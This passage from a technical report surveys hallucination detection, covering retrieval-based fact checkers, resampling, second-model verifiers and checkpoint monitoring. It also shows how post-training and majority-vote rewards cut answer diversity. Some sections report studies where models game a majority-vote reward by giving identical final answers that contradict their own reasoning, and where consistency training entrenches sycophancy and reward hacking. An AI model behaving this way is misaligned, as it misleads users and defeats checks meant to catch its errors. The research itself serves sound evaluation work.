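$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

If Wikipedia supports 20 of 25 claims, the score is 0.8. Every claim counts equally, and omissions don't lower the score, so a model can raise it by writing less.

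Min and colleagues first paid people to check the claims in biographies written by three systems. The scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The best automated estimates came within two percentage points of these figures, but this is weak evidence that they judged single claims correctly, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. On ChatGPT's biographies, a small LLaMA model with an added statistical test estimated the score at 58.7%. ChatGPT judged individual claims better but estimated 65.1%, because it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. The better judge of individual claims is more useful for deciding which claims to delete, even if its overall estimate is further off.

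SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) checks facts against the web instead of a single Wikipedia page. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), a model splits the text into facts, writes search queries for each one and judges it by the results. This covers far more subjects but takes many searches, an average of 107 per text according to *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

### Checkers in 2025 and 2026

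Newer checkers try to search less. VeriFastScore (2025) searches for evidence on whole sentences and uses a trained model to extract and judge the claims in roughly one pass. FIRE (2025) searches for evidence on one claim at a time and stops when it can judge the claim. Both still treat related claims separately to some degree. Zheng and colleagues found that 24% to 67% of the links earlier checkers retrieved for a text were repeats.

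The checker EAVer is a small model trained on 1,447 worked checks by Claude Opus 4.8. It groups claims about the same person or event and rates its confidence in each claim. If its confidence is high for the whole group, it judges the claims without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the group and writes a short memo of the results, which it can reuse for later claims.

The table gives results on FaStFact-Bench, a set of human-labeled texts that differ from those EAVer trained on. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. The search counts are averages over this set and a second one.

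| Checker | Searches per text | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 65% | 47% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62% | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 61% | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69% | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65% | 36% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 74% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 without search | 0 | 72% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B without search | 0 | 54% | 90% |

Even the best checkers accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8, without searching, had a higher macro-F1 than every system that searched except EAVer. The systems differ in other ways too, so this doesn't mean that search is useless. The test also scores only claims whose wording closely matches the annotators' version, and FActScore split these texts into claims so differently that few matched. On the second set, which resembles the training data of VeriFastScore and EAVer, Opus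 did worse than both and accepted 69% of the unsupported claims.

Judging claims is now cheap. In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), a GPT model judged 27,751 medical claims for $149.82, or about half a cent per claim, not counting retrieval. If a web search also cost half a cent, SAFE's searches would add about 53 cents per text and EAVer's less than two cents. For an answer with 25 claims, one search and one judgement per claim would cost about 26 cents. Checking the same answer by resampling takes ten more long answers and about 250 comparisons, so checking against outside evidence is not always more expensive.

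Human checking costs much more, especially when it is thorough. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim, mostly for one person to check each claim against Wikipedia. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, paid about $7.50 per claim for three people to read up to ten web pages each.

### How checks against sources fail

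Sources may neither support nor refute a claim. Niwa and colleagues collected 1,913 claims from eleven models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. The evidence supported 929 of the claims and refuted 250. For another 559 it did neither, although the annotators had pages to read for almost every claim. The remaining 175 were opinions or other statements that nobody could judge true or false. A checker like FActScore has only two labels, "supported" and "not supported". Even if it made no mistakes, it would label 809 of these claims "not supported", although the sources contradict only 250 (31%) of them.

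An unsupported claim can also be true. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for evidence for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support. They found it for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere that Wikipedia did not mention. In a separate sample of 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT judge, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. To reject the claim that an actor appeared in a film, for example, a judge may need to read the whole page and notice that the film is missing.

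**Stale documents.** A correct document can become outdated. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, for example when a company changed a policy, so they labelled each claim as of a stated date. Giving the judge that date made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 5. A checker should therefore compare the documents' dates with the date in question before judging. FActScore's original tests used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023, so a correct claim about a later event would be counted as unsupported.

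An outside source can contain the same error as the text being checked. PerplexityAI wrote that the 2014 film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. Wikipedia made the same statement, citing a news article that did not support it, while a table on Wikipedia listed only one award. A judge given the Wikipedia sentence without the table would accept the claim. Two documents that agree are only one piece of evidence if one copied the other. The presence of a citation is not a reliable sign of support either, since PerplexityAI gave citations for 36% of its supported sentences and 38% of its unsupported ones. Alansari and Luqman call retrieval-based checks extremely sensitive to the quality of the external knowledge. Niwa and colleagues dealt with this by accepting evidence only from 1,397 vetted web domains, such as those of government bodies and newspapers.

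**A judge can misread the evidence.** The next table gives macro-F1 scores for two models judging Niwa and colleagues' claims with different amounts of evidence. Each model chose between supported, refuted and not enough information, and random guessing would score 0.31.

| What the judge receives | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Short extracts from up to ten pages | 0.70 | 0.71 |
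| Most or all of the page that annotators cited | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Only the passage that annotators cited | 0.77 | 0.75 |

Evidence helps a good deal, but both models still make many mistakes even when given the deciding passage. The ten extracts always included that passage, so a checker that had to find it would probably do worse. Both models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details. With the full page, Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the details.

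The prompt can change a judge's verdicts too. Four smaller open models tended to accept a claim when they also saw the answer it came from, and the share of claims that one of them marked as supported rose from 54% to 93%. It is safer to rewrite each claim to make sense by itself and give the judge only the claim and the evidence. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), GPT-4o picked the better of two long factual answers. Changing the prompt and the way its verdict was read raised its agreement with the reference labels from 63% to 78%.

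### The same texts checked both ways

Min and colleagues also tried a version of SelfCheckGPT on their model-written biographies. A small LLaMA judge compared each claim with more samples from the model that wrote the biography, and the majority verdict decided whether the claim counted as supported. The table gives F1 scores for finding unsupported claims, all with the same judge.

| Method | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies |
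|---|---|---|
| Flag every claim | 71% | 58% |
| Judge without evidence | 61% | 52% |
| Compare with further samples | 66% | 48% |
| Compare with Wikipedia passages | 79% | 62% |
| Wikipedia passages plus the statistical test | 83% | 71% |

Comparing samples did worse than flagging everything, while retrieval did better. With ChatGPT as the judge, retrieval reached 88% and 80%. Manakul and colleagues had found a smaller advantage when they replaced their samples with the opening of a Wikipedia article. Min and colleagues suggest the advantage was smaller because the people in that test were better known. Resampling is therefore a weaker substitute for evidence on obscure subjects, where evidence is also hardest to find.

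Cherif got the opposite result with very small models. The table gives the AUROC of all six methods on the same 600 responses.

| Method | What it relies on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model's own rating of its claims | 0.69 |
| Self-consistency | Agreement between claims in five samples | 0.64 |
| Natural language inference | Whether a supplied passage entails the claims | 0.58 |
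| Semantic entropy | The spread of meanings in five samples | 0.53 |
| Judge model | Another model's verdict on the claims | 0.51 |
| Retrieval-based verification | Passages from a search | 0.45 |

The retrieval method gave nearly every response the same score, about 0.94, where 1 means no support. It evidently found almost no support for true or false responses alike, so the result reflects a failure of that system more than a weakness of evidence in general. Cherif also reversed the scores of the last three methods after finding that they tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. Reversing the scores changes an AUROC of A to 1 − A, so the retrieval method's overall AUROC would have been 0.55 without the reversal.

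Pooling three very different question sets also exaggerates the gap between self-consistency and retrieval. On Natural Questions alone, self-consistency scored 0.64 and retrieval 0.61. When Cherif averaged over nine combinations of model and question set, the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. The test therefore gives little reason to prefer self-consistency to retrieval, though it shows how badly an untested retrieval system can perform.

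### Are the two approaches complementary?

Searching and resampling can each find errors that the other can't. A search can expose a false claim that the model repeats in every sample, if some document covers the point. Resampling needs no document, so it can raise doubts about the roughly one-third of ChatGPT's contradictions that Mündler and colleagues could not resolve using online sources.

A second check adds less when it catches the same errors as the first, and F1 scores do not show this overlap. Suppose a set of 500 claims contains 100 false ones, of which resampling catches 50 and retrieval catches 70. If a claim is flagged whenever either check flags it, the two together catch between 70 and 100 of the false claims, or 85 if their successes are independent. If each check also wrongly flags 10% of the 400 true claims, again independently, together they flag 76 of them, and precision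 falls from 64% for retrieval alone to 53%.

Checking a claim against further samples and checking it against outside sources may not be independent tests if the same model judges both. One of the biographies that Min and colleagues tested called the architect Samuel Oboh Nigerian. Wikipedia calls him Canadian, but the LLaMA judge accepted the claim with no evidence, with further samples for comparison, and with Wikipedia passages. Min and colleagues attribute this to a strong association between the name and the nationality. The statistical test, which estimates how likely each word of the claim is given similar text in Wikipedia, rejected the claim.

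Unlike a contradiction, retrieval can also confirm that a claim is true. Suppose a model gives the birth year of Helen Marsh, the invented botanist, as 1921 in one answer and 1923 in another. If no document mentions her, the contradiction still reveals an error, but the user can only remove the year or say that it is unknown. If a reliable register gives 1921, the user can keep that year even though resampling flagged it.

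### A second model as a middle course

A second model may have learned something that the first did not, and asking it takes less work than finding and reading documents. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first tested how much better error detection could get using only a single model's answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a program estimate how strongly each answer entails each of the others, giving a 10-by-10 table. Semantic entropy and similar scores are all calculated from this table. To find out how well the best possible calculation would do, they trained a neural network to predict from the table whether the model's main answer was wrong.

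On two question sets and with three models, the best existing score came very close to the trained network. This suggests that cleverer formulas for the same samples will gain little, although the network only approximates the true limit, and that limit applies to short answers and to information about which answers entail each other. The best score also varied by setting, so a user without labelled answers may not know which to choose.

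Xue and colleagues then sampled ten answers from a second model, the verifier. They measured disagreement among the first model's answers, and between the two models' answers, as 1 minus the average entailment over pairs of answers. Of the ten invented answers about Freeman from earlier, five gave 1955, three 1960 and two 1957. If answers entail each other only when the years match, the average entailment among these ten is (25 + 9 + 4)/100 = 0.38 and the disagreement is 0.62. If the verifier answers 1957 nine times and 1955 once, the average between the models is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.23 and the disagreement is 0.77.

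To save money, the method calls the verifier only for uncertain cases:

1. If the first model's disagreement with itself is below a lower threshold, accept the answer.
2. If it is above an upper threshold, flag the answer.
3. If it lies in between, sample the verifier and flag the answer if the two models' disagreement is above a third threshold.

With illustrative thresholds of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5, the Freeman answer goes to the verifier and the method flags it. If the first model had answered 1955 all ten times, its disagreement would have been 0, and the method would have accepted the answer without calling the verifier, even though the disagreement between the models would have been 0.9. The method therefore skips the verifier for errors that a model repeats every time, which are the ones resampling misses. A user mainly worried about repeated errors can set the lower threshold to zero so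 that unanimous answers also go to the verifier, but will then have to pay for more calls or check fewer of the doubtful answers.

Xue and colleagues tested 20 pairs of models on three question sets. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, asking it about every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Getting 95% of this gain required asking about 72% to 87% of the questions, and getting 70% of it required about 40% to 49%, so the savings are modest. A large verifier can also account for most of the computation, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes about ten times as much per answer as one with 7 billion. A weaker verifier sometimes helped too, but it worked better when asked about only some of the questions. The method needs a few hundred questions with known answers to set the thresholds, although thresholds from one group of questions worked nearly as well on other groups from the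 same set.

Two models can share an error when both have learned the same myth, when a name or question suggests the same default answer, or when both finished training before the facts changed. Tan and colleagues found a 9.6% overlap for one pair of models, but that figure may not hold elsewhere, since all five of Churilov's models invented 104 of the same package names. Models from the same developer or with similar training data are probably more likely to share errors, so a verifier from another company is the better choice. When two models disagree about an obscure fact, both may be guessing. Without evidence, GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 and Sonnet 5 scored 0.60, so even a capable second model can be quite unreliable when it works from memory.

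### A short factual answer

For a single question such as a date or a name, looking up the answer in a trusted source is often quicker than any other check. With many answers to check, or no obvious source, a sensible order is:

1. Ask whether anyone could know the answer and whether it may have changed since the model's training. Set aside questions that have no answer, and search at once for anything that may have changed.
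2. Sample five to ten further answers, with one or two of them to a reworded question. Look up any answer on which the samples conflict.
3. Put the question to a model from another developer, including when the first model's answers all agree. Look up the answer if the two models differ.
4. Look up a random sample of the answers that passed, to estimate how many errors remain.

If a mistake would do harm, look up every answer, whatever the samples say.

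### A long biography

A biography contains too many claims to search for each one separately, but many of them concern the same people and events, so one search can cover several.

1. Read the text for contradictions and put its dates on a timeline.
2. Split the text into claims that make sense by themselves, and group them by person or event.
3. Search once or twice for each group, starting with the claims that matter most. Mark each claim as supported, refuted or not found, and keep the passage that decides it.
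4. Reread the passage for every refuted claim and for the most important supported ones, since judges make mistakes in both directions.
5. Resample only the claims for which the search found nothing. Remove those that the new answers contradict, and mark the rest as unverified.

Someone with hundreds of biographies to check and a small budget can reverse the order, resampling first and searching only for the claims that few samples support. That search will miss false claims that the model repeats across samples, so it should also cover a random selection of the remaining claims.

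### A report on events after training

If the events happened after the model's training, its samples can agree only by guessing alike or by repeating an older state of affairs. A second model has the same problem unless its training ended later. The check should therefore start with documents:

1. Fix the date for which the report should be correct, and add it to every claim that could change, such as who holds an office.
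2. Search for documents from after the event, and prefer the original announcement or dataset to articles that repeat it.
3. Judge each claim against the deciding passage, without showing the judge the rest of the report.
4. Compare documents that conflict. Two casualty figures from different days can both have been the official count when they appeared.
5. Look for contradictions within the report, and sample further answers from the model with the same documents in its prompt. If those answers still conflict, search again.
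6. Remove any claim about a recent event that no document supports.

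## How training weakens the signal

Comparing samples can catch an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer, and training can change how often it does. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant in further stages, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers which one to favour. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. Any of these stages can make the model give the same answer more often, and some rewards directly encourage this.

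### Where the variety goes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced the loss of variety through Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. They tested 13 of these copies, or checkpoints, on 15 tasks ranging from maths and programming to summaries and stories. Each checkpoint had 7 billion parameters and answered each prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6. They measured variety mainly by the average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt, which is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing.

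The checkpoints follow three routes from the same base model. The Think models learned from 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models and write out their reasoning before answering. The Instruct models started from the fine-tuned Think model, learned from 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and answer directly. The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages and began with reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

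| Route | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The two full routes ended with nearly the same amount of variety but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the training data, since the Think models had only two teachers. The Instruct model recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety when its training moved on to examples from more sources, which fits that explanation.

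Training reduced the variety of meaning in the models' answers, while their range of words and phrases stayed the same or grew. Averaged over the tasks, 16 samples from the base model amounted to about 3.4 distinct answers, and 16 from the finished models to about 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the finished models' figure was 1.3. Suppressing the Think models' written reasoning made them less accurate but restored almost none of the variety in meaning, so a checker can't recover the lost signal by asking for a direct answer.

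A model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer different answers, so a loss of variety doesn't always mean a loss of signal. On GSM8K, the base model was right in 56% of attempts and the Think model in 93%. To separate this effect from other losses of variety, Karouzos and colleagues also measured variety among correct answers alone on six tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, 83% of the loss in variety remained among correct answers. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained, and the rest of the loss came from the removal of wrong answers.

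A checker needs to know how a model behaves on the questions it still gets wrong, and neither figure measures this. A model with little variety overall may get few questions wrong and vary its answers to those, which resampling would expose, or it may get many wrong and repeat the same answer to each, which resampling would miss. The Think model lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, which is concerning because that test is built around common misconceptions, where models already tend to repeat their errors.

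### Detection before and after fine-tuning

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety, not how well a check finds hallucinations. Li and colleagues measured detection before and after fine-tuning, but on three models that had already gone through post-training. Neither study therefore shows how much worse a checker performs after a base model is trained into an assistant. Simhi and colleagues came closer by comparing two Mistral models, but they studied token probabilities rather than disagreement between samples.

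Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model with the usual one answer per question and tested semantic entropy on three question sets. Its AUROC rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, from an average of 0.71 to 0.74, but the models' accuracy fell in eight of the nine, from an average of 40% to 35%. Fine-tuning may have made the models less reliable at recalling facts they had learned, and errors of that kind tend to vary between samples. Detection scores can therefore improve when a model gets worse, so comparing two versions requires both AUROC and accuracy.

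### What a majority-vote reward does to one question

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. For maths problems, developers can compare each answer with an answer key, but someone has to write the key. A majority-vote reward needs no key. The model answers each question many times, and every sample that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The idea comes from work by Wang, Wei and colleagues, who found that the most common of many answers is right more often than a single answer.

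Consider one question, and let $p_a$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$. Call the most common answer $m$. The average reward is then $p_m$, since that is the share of samples that give $m$. Reinforcement learning compares each sample's reward with this average, and the difference is the sample's advantage:

$$A_m = 1 - p_m, \qquad A_b = -p_m \quad \text{for every other answer } b$$

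The leading answer has a positive advantage whenever $p_m$ is below 1, and every rival has a negative advantage. This is true whether or not the leading answer is correct.

To see where this leads, suppose that the probabilities come from scores $z$ through the softmax function at temperature 1, as in the example at the start of this report. The basic training update, known as a policy gradient, changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage:

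$$\Delta z_m = \eta\, p_m (1-p_m), \qquad \Delta z_b = -\eta\, p_b\, p_m$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the update. The leader's score goes up and every other score goes down, so $p_m$ rises. For small updates, its rate of growth is

$$\frac{dp_m}{dt} = p_m^2\Big[(1-p_m)^2 + \sum_{b \ne m} p_b^2\Big]$$

where $t$ is the number of updates multiplied by $\eta$. The right-hand side is positive until $p_m$ reaches 1. At that point every sample earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the question has no further effect on training.

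The table applies these updates, with $\eta = 1$, to the model that gives 1955, 1960 and 1948 as a year of birth.

| Updates | 1955 | 1960 | 1948 | Entropy | Chance that ten more samples all give 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 1.20 bits | 2% |
| 5 | 88% | 8% | 4% | 0.63 bits | 28% |
| 10 | 93% | 4% | 2% | 0.41 bits | 51% |

If 1955 is right, ten updates raise the model's accuracy from 67% to 93%. If 1960 is right, they lower it from 24% to 4%. If the true year is 1957, the model is wrong every time before and after the updates, and its errors only become harder to notice. In all three cases, the lower bound on the error rate that a checker can derive from disagreement, $1 - p_m$, falls from 33% to 7%.

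With an answer key, training on the 1957 case would leave the model's guesses as scattered as they were, because no sample gives the right year and so every reward and every advantage is 0. The majority-vote reward instead turns those guesses into a self-consistent error.

The derivation makes two simplifications. First, it assumes enough samples for the vote to find the leading answer. If two answers are nearly tied, chance decides the early votes, and whichever answer pulls ahead then keeps growing. Second, it treats each question as if it had its own scores, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every question. Later experiments showed that the first simplification matters little but the second matters a lot.

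### Gains first, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in maths, with a majority-vote reward. Each update used 16 problems, with 32 answers per problem. They trained the model separately on three collections of problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems that were not used in training.

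The model's peak accuracy was about twice its accuracy before training, whichever collection it trained on. On two of the collections, it matched a copy trained with the answer key. On the third, DAPO, a collection of about 17,400 harder problems, it got about 75% as far as that copy. Accuracy there peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the copy with the answer key kept improving. Training on the collection of 12,000 easier problems also collapsed when it ran for more than two passes through the data.

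The reward jumped when the model collapsed, which means that the samples had begun to agree almost completely. The distance between the model's output probabilities and those of the original model jumped at the same moment. After the collapse, the model responded to every problem with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this strategy is optimal under the reward, because samples that all give the same answer always win the vote.

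Training can be just as bad for a checker when accuracy does not collapse. When the researchers trained the model directly on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, accuracy rose slightly above what voting with the untrained model achieved, then levelled off. But the model ended up giving the same answer each time on nearly every problem, so nearly all its remaining errors were self-consistent, and resampling could not have separated them from its correct answers.

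### Agreement without accuracy

*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same process on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-7B. The majority share, the proportion of samples that give the most common answer, climbed much faster when the reward came from a majority vote than when it came from an answer key. Accuracy stopped improving around update 125, after the majority share had reached its ceiling.

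Their results also show how often a model can be wrong despite such agreement. The model got 7.5% of the AIME problems right before training, 22% after training on votes, and 63% after training on the correct answers to the same problems. So about 78% of its answers were still wrong after training on votes had pushed agreement as high as it would go. These problems are very hard for a model of this size, so its most common answer was usually wrong from the start. On MATH-500, an easier set, training on votes raised accuracy from 59% to 80%.

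Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested majority voting on more kinds of models and more subjects. Only models specialised in maths improved overall. Qwen2.5-3B, a general model that they trained on science problems, improved at first but collapsed after about 500 updates.

Two of the model's answers from update 846 illustrate the collapse. One problem was to find how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water to get a solution of a given strength. In its reasoning, the model multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 g per mole and correctly got 68.4 g, but it gave 0 as its final answer. The other problem was to find the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model again reached the correct formula in its reasoning but answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward because the final answer in every other sample was also 0.

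The final answers agree completely, so comparing them would reveal nothing here, but comparing each answer with its own reasoning would flag both responses. Training for agreement between final answers does not remove contradictions between an answer and its reasoning, and it created one in each of these two cases.

### Stable faults grow stronger

Majority voting is one of many ways to train a model to agree with itself. Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven others in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Some train the model on whichever of its own answers scores best by some measure, such as its own confidence. Others train it to respond the same way to differently worded prompts. Related methods are common. According to the paper, the developers of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 all used procedures that select among a model's own outputs.

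The researchers trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways, producing 108 faulty models. They then applied the consistency methods to these models. The table gives the share of training runs in which the fault became less frequent. With a method that had no systematic effect, this would happen in about 50% of runs.

| Fault | Runs in which it became less frequent |
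|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training on bad advice | 72% |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how someone scores the work | 63% |
| Spurious correlations: relying on misleading cues in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy: confirming a user's mistaken claim | 25% |

Sycophancy is the fault closest to hallucination. If a user says that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 and asks whether that is right, a sycophantic model says yes, although the answer is 6. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies and strengthens behaviour that is stable. To test this, they compared the training answers that a small and a large model produced for the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy, which tends to follow one template of praise and agreement.

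In a control experiment, researchers trained models on one of their own answers per prompt, without choosing among several, and sycophancy fell slightly, by 0.7 percentage points. It rose by 4.2 points when they trained on the answer the model was most confident in, and by 7.8 points when they trained on the model's revision of its own draft. For the other faults, training on the model's own text seemed to matter more than choosing among answers.

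The pattern resembles the majority-vote derivation's prediction for factual errors, that training replaces varying wrong answers with the most common answer and entrenches wrong answers that are already the most common. The evidence is indirect because majority voting was not among the seven methods and the faults were artificial. Sycophancy also rose by about 20 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in versions already trained to follow instructions. When a question contains a claim, resampling the answer with the claim removed can reduce the problem.

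### Why wrong votes can still teach

Training on votes can teach a model to solve problems whose leading answer was wrong at the start. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which voting over 64 samples solved 66% of MATH-500 before training on votes and 85% after. If every wrong vote only strengthened a wrong answer, accuracy could have risen at most to the share of questions whose leading answer was right at the start, about 66%.

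Their explanation is that a model learns from many questions at once. Each update adds up the changes computed from all the questions in a batch and applies the sum to parameters they share. For batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong vote therefore barely affects its own question, and its effect on the others depends on whether the wrong votes push in the same direction.

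Wilson and colleagues split the update into a part that points the same way as the update from an answer key and a sideways part caused by wrong votes. The size of the sideways part, relative to the answer-key update, is $R$, where

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

Here $B$ is the number of questions in the batch and $\varepsilon$ is the share with a wrong vote. The errors have typical size $s_e$, and the answer-key contributions have typical size $s_g$. $\rho_e$ measures how much the errors point in a common direction, and $\rho_g$ measures the same for the answer-key contributions, where 0 means not at all.

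Suppose 30% of the votes are wrong, errors and answer-key contributions are the same size, and $\rho_g$ is 0.022, close to the measured value. If the errors have no common direction, $R$ is 0.47 with 16 questions per batch and 0.21 with 256, and keeps shrinking as batches grow. If the errors align with one another as strongly as the answer-key contributions do, $R$ is 0.35 with 256 questions and never falls below 0.3, however large the batch.

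In measurements on five models, wrong votes had almost no common direction, about as little as a random reward. Deliberately flipping 20% of the correct rewards at random left the expected update pointing the same way as with the answer key. Flipping 20% by a rule based on response length lowered the cosine between the two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated) to 0.29. At 31% the cosine was negative, so training would have moved the model the wrong way.

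Training also corrected some wrong majority answers on problems outside the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base's most common answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard problems. After 20 updates with a majority-vote reward, its most common answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would explain.

This is good evidence that voting can teach real skill in maths, but it comes only from short runs of one model, which ended well before the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse. An identically prepared model trained with an answer key still ended ahead. The theory also predicts trouble when many questions share the same error, as with widespread misconceptions, and when training repeatedly returns to the same questions. Misconceptions are common on factual questions, so the good maths results may not carry over to them.

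Even in these runs, agreement grew faster than accuracy. The gap between average reward and accuracy rose from 0.09 to 0.15 with votes but stayed at 0.09 to 0.10 with the answer key. On MATH-500, training with votes made a single sample about 24 percentage points more accurate, but the majority answer of 64 samples gained less than 3. The difference between those two accuracies, which exists only because samples disagree, shrank by about 21 points with votes and 16 with the answer key. Both kinds of training reduced disagreement, but training with votes reduced it more and improved accuracy less.

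### Remedies that protect accuracy

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, along with their correct answers. Accuracy on this small set peaked at nearly the same update as accuracy on the competition problems, so they could use it to decide when to stop.

They also took the votes once, from the original model, and kept them fixed during training, which removes the incentive to drift towards one universal answer. This kept training stable and performed about as well as updating the votes. Wilson and colleagues, however, found fixed votes nearly as accurate as fresh ones but much less effective at moving the model in the direction of the answer key. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns accuracy over a long run and the other concerns single updates, and the studies used different models.

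A third approach is to train on only the easiest third of the problems, where the model's most common answer is more often right. Shafayat and colleagues could pick these without an answer key by choosing the problems where the largest share of the model's answers agreed. The model did not collapse after three passes through them, and it did about as well as one trained on the whole collection with the answer key.

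Yang and colleagues give a question less weight when its samples already agree, for example when 32 samples contain three or fewer distinct answers. Combining this penalty with a refined voting rule raised average accuracy on three test sets from 51.6% to 53.3%. The gain is small, and the penalty doesn't distinguish questions the model has learned from those on which it has settled on a wrong answer.

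Rahman and colleagues had more success by preparing the model before reinforcement learning. Llama 3.2 3B gained little from votes until they trained it on full worked solutions, and it gained most when they had also trained it on a lot of extra mathematical text. Training on the final solutions without the reasoning did not help.

None of these remedies is designed to preserve disagreement among a model's answers to questions it still gets wrong. Fixed votes, for example, reward one answer per question, so the probability of that answer rises towards 1 whether or not it is right. A developer who follows all this advice could therefore get a more accurate model but leave users with a weaker check for hallucinations.

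### Fine-tuning for disagreement

Li and colleagues worked on detection directly, first measuring how often a model repeats the same hallucination. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave the identical answer in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. A method that relies on disagreement can catch these only by chance, which otherwise limits its recall there to about 88%.

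The experiments used two kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from several paraphrases of the answer to each question. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and a separate prompt was used to discard any set that did not all agree. In the second, a form of preference training, the model learned to favour a list of differently worded answers over a list of near-identical ones. The table gives the averages over three models and three question sets.

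| Training | AUROC of semantic entropy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 40% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one answer per question | 0.74 | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on several wordings | 0.75 | 39% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.75 | 41% |
| Both | 0.76 | 39% |

The gains in AUROC are modest, and ordinary fine-tuning accounts for about half of the largest one. Preference training looks like the best option, because it improved detection without reducing accuracy. Sampling at a higher temperature, or with other methods that vary the output, did not work as well as fine-tuning.

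Fine-tuning on several wordings can also make a model's answers differ in their facts, perhaps because spreading probability over many openings for a sentence gives other answers a chance to appear. All the openings lead to the same answer if the model has learned the fact, but they can lead to different answers if it hasn't. Consistent with this, semantic entropy rose for all answers after fine-tuning, but more for wrong ones. At a threshold that passed 80% of correct answers, the share of hallucinations that also passed fell from 34% to 19% on Natural Questions and from 30% to 22% on SQuAD.

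Li and colleagues report that disagreement among the fine-tuned model's samples also helped to predict errors by the original model. An organisation that runs an open model could therefore keep it for answering and use a fine-tuned copy only for checking. All the tests used short answers, so the benefit for biographies and other long texts is unknown.

### Monitoring checkpoints

Developers who train with a reward for agreement can see that reward rise without learning whether the model is improving. To keep track of both, they can test every checkpoint on the same questions with known answers:

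1. Choose a few hundred questions that are not in the training data and resemble the text the check will cover. Include some common misconceptions.
2. At each checkpoint, generate one answer to judge and ten further samples, always with the same prompts and temperature.
3. Record the accuracy, the average majority share and the difference between them.
4. Record the check's recall, precision and AUROC, and the number of wrong answers that every sample repeats.

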